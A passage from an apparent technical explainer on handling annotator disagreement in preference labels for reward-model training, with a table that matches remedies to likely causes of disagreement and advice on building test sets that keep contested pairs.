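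The differences between the five models in the ensemble show how uncertain the score is, not how much readers disagree. If the models were trained on thousands of labels for pairs that split readers evenly, all five would predict a margin close to zero. The ensemble also does not protect against a bias that all its models have learned.

### Choosing a method

| Likely cause of disagreement | One label per pair | Three or more labels per pair |
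|---|---|---|
| Random mistakes by similar annotators | Put a flip rate estimated from repeats into the loss | Use the same loss on every individual label |
| Some annotators are much less careful | Down-weight those who fail planted checks | Estimate reliability, starting from planted checks |
| Annotators miss a fact | Check the facts and collect a new label | Do the same, for split pairs and a sample of unanimous ones |
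| Different priorities that the developer wants to keep | Train on all labels as they are | Use soft labels, or predict a spread |
| Different priorities that the guidelines should settle | Clarify the guidelines and collect a new label | Do the same, starting with split pairs |
| Guesses on close pairs | Offer "about equal" and "can't judge" | Drop pairs on which people contradict themselves |
| A bias that annotators share | Collect better labels | Collect better labels |

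These choices are based mostly on each method's assumptions, because no experiment described here compares the methods on long texts with human disagreement. With one label per pair, the developer can't see which pairs are contested. Methods such as RE-PO use a model's predictions instead, which is risky when the annotator has information the model lacks.

If the cause of the disagreement is unknown, training on every individual label is a reasonable default because it doesn't discard anyone's view. The developer can then compare other methods with it on a test set of carefully labelled pairs, including those on which annotators disagree. If those pairs were removed, a method that suppresses minority opinions could look better only because the test set omitted those opinions.

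Most datasets need more than one remedy, and it's best to correct factual mistakes before softening labels. For the diabetes pair, that means training on the ten-to-two split if B has the wrong dose, and on the original seven-to-five split if both answers are accurate.
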